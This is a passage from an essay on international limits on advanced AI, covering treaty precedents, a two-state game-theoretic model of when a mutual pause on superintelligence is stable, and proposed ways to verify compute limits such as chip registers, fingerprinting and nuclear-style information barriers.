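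The states that want a treaty could write one without the others, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in 1997. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Their decision is some of the best evidence for the weaker version of the claim, because it shows supporters of a limit that had held for a quarter of a century abandoning it when a dangerous neighbour ignored it.

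A separate series of summits deals with responsible military use of AI and produces only voluntary statements. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed text, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The Trump administration dislikes multilateral declarations in general, so the decline may have little to do with AI. Even so, broad agreement has become harder to reach, while the two countries have started to talk to each other directly.

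### When a pause is in a state's own interest

These agreements are all modest, and people who want to pause the development of superintelligence are asking for much more. The standard objection to a pause is the prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues use a model of two states to work out when that dilemma does not apply. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

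A state that races and wins runs the 15 percent risk of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is slower. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so W is the advantage of coming first. C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the greater it is, the less a state gains by racing.

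A mutual pause is stable if the following holds for each state:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If two rivals are equal (P is one half), the winner takes everything (W = 1), and σ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. If both governments think that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, neither gains by breaking the pause. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each does better to pause even while the other races. The table gives the payoffs for three values of C.

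| Harm from losing control (C) | Both pause | One races, the other pauses | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 each | 0.57 for the racer, 0.06 for the other | 0.28 each | Only racing |
| 4 | 0.50 each | 0.20 for the racer, −0.31 for the other | −0.18 each | Both pausing, or both racing |
| 10 | 0.50 each | −0.53 for the racer, −1.04 for the other | −1.08 each | Only pausing |

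In the middle row, a state should pause if it sees at least a 31 percent chance that its rival will too. Diplomacy can make much more difference here than in the other rows, because a believable promise is enough to change what both sides do.

Rivals who are less hostile to each other need less fear to agree on limits. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect.

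The state that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will keep to a mutual pause for almost any C above zero, while its rival needs a C of about 3.1. By Roussel and colleagues' own formula, a pause that binds both sides requires the least fear when they are exactly equal, even though the paper describes the temptation to sprint as greatest when they are nearly equal. Building a large American lead before negotiating would therefore give China more reason to refuse, unless America offered it a share of the benefits.

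Two of the model's assumptions favour a pause. First, the pause is only a delay. Somebody still builds a safe superintelligence afterwards, and equal rivals each keep an even chance of being the one who does. A government that expected the pause to be permanent would value it differently. Second, the model ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken. If racing brought the same gain in speed but a government put the danger at 1 percent instead of 15, a mutual pause would be stable only if losing control were at least about 38 times as bad as victory is good. Many officials who want to race believe something like this, so the dispute is mostly about how dangerous the technology is, which game theory can't settle.

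Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid. Their evidence, mainly from 2023 and 2024, includes expert warnings, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The incidents of 2026 and the accord that followed them are better evidence, although Trump coupled the accord with a call to press ahead.

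They also note that a pause could serve both states and still fail because neither could verify it.

### How one state could check another

The pledge on military AI may be the hardest to check. The same drone can wait for human approval or attack without it, depending on its software, which a technician can change overnight. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each weapon keep a sealed, tamper-proof record of who approved each attack, which investigators could open if anyone suspected a violation. The records would help establish the facts after an atrocity, but armies are reluctant to share their combat records. The records would also prove only that someone approved each attack, and an operator who approves hundreds of targets a day may not have thought about any of them.

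Limits on training large models look more promising, because training needs things that outsiders can see or count. Each proposal has a weakness that the next is meant to fix.

Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its electricity use from its cooling equipment and power lines, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

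A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said it was. The 1987 treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles is a good precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the missiles that came out without seeing how they were made.

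The weakness of a register is that it could miss chips already in circulation, and with them a serious project. These chips include the equivalent of 660,000 H100s diverted to China, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. If a government gathered all the diverted chips in one place and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed, it could train a model with 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks. That is ten times the amount of computation at which California's 2025 safety law begins to apply.

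In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the developer's account of its training. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of the registered chips hold a fingerprint of a forbidden model, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

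This needs chips that owners can't tamper with, and both governments would have to trust whoever designed them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, while some members of Congress wanted chips that report their own location. A Chinese official has good reason to suspect that an American chip that reports to inspectors might also report to American intelligence, and an American official would suspect the same of a Chinese chip.

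**People.** Foreign inspectors could work inside companies, much as Amodei wants outside evaluators to do at home. They would see the most, but would also be best placed to spy. Governments can protect employees who report violations, and intelligence services can find a few of the violations that go unreported. Pasechnik showed how much one insider can reveal, but he came forward after the Soviet Union had been cheating for most of two decades, and nobody expects to have that long to catch cheating on superintelligence.

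Nuclear scientists have worked on ways to verify agreements without exposing secrets. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a device to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon it came from. The device took detailed measurements but hid them from the inspector, who saw only a red or a green light. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, it lowered the access that an inspector needed. A similar device might confirm that a data centre had stayed under an agreed limit without revealing what it was computing, if American and Chinese engineers built it together and each side could take copies apart. The engineers had working prototypes of the nuclear device by 2002, but the governments never put it into use.
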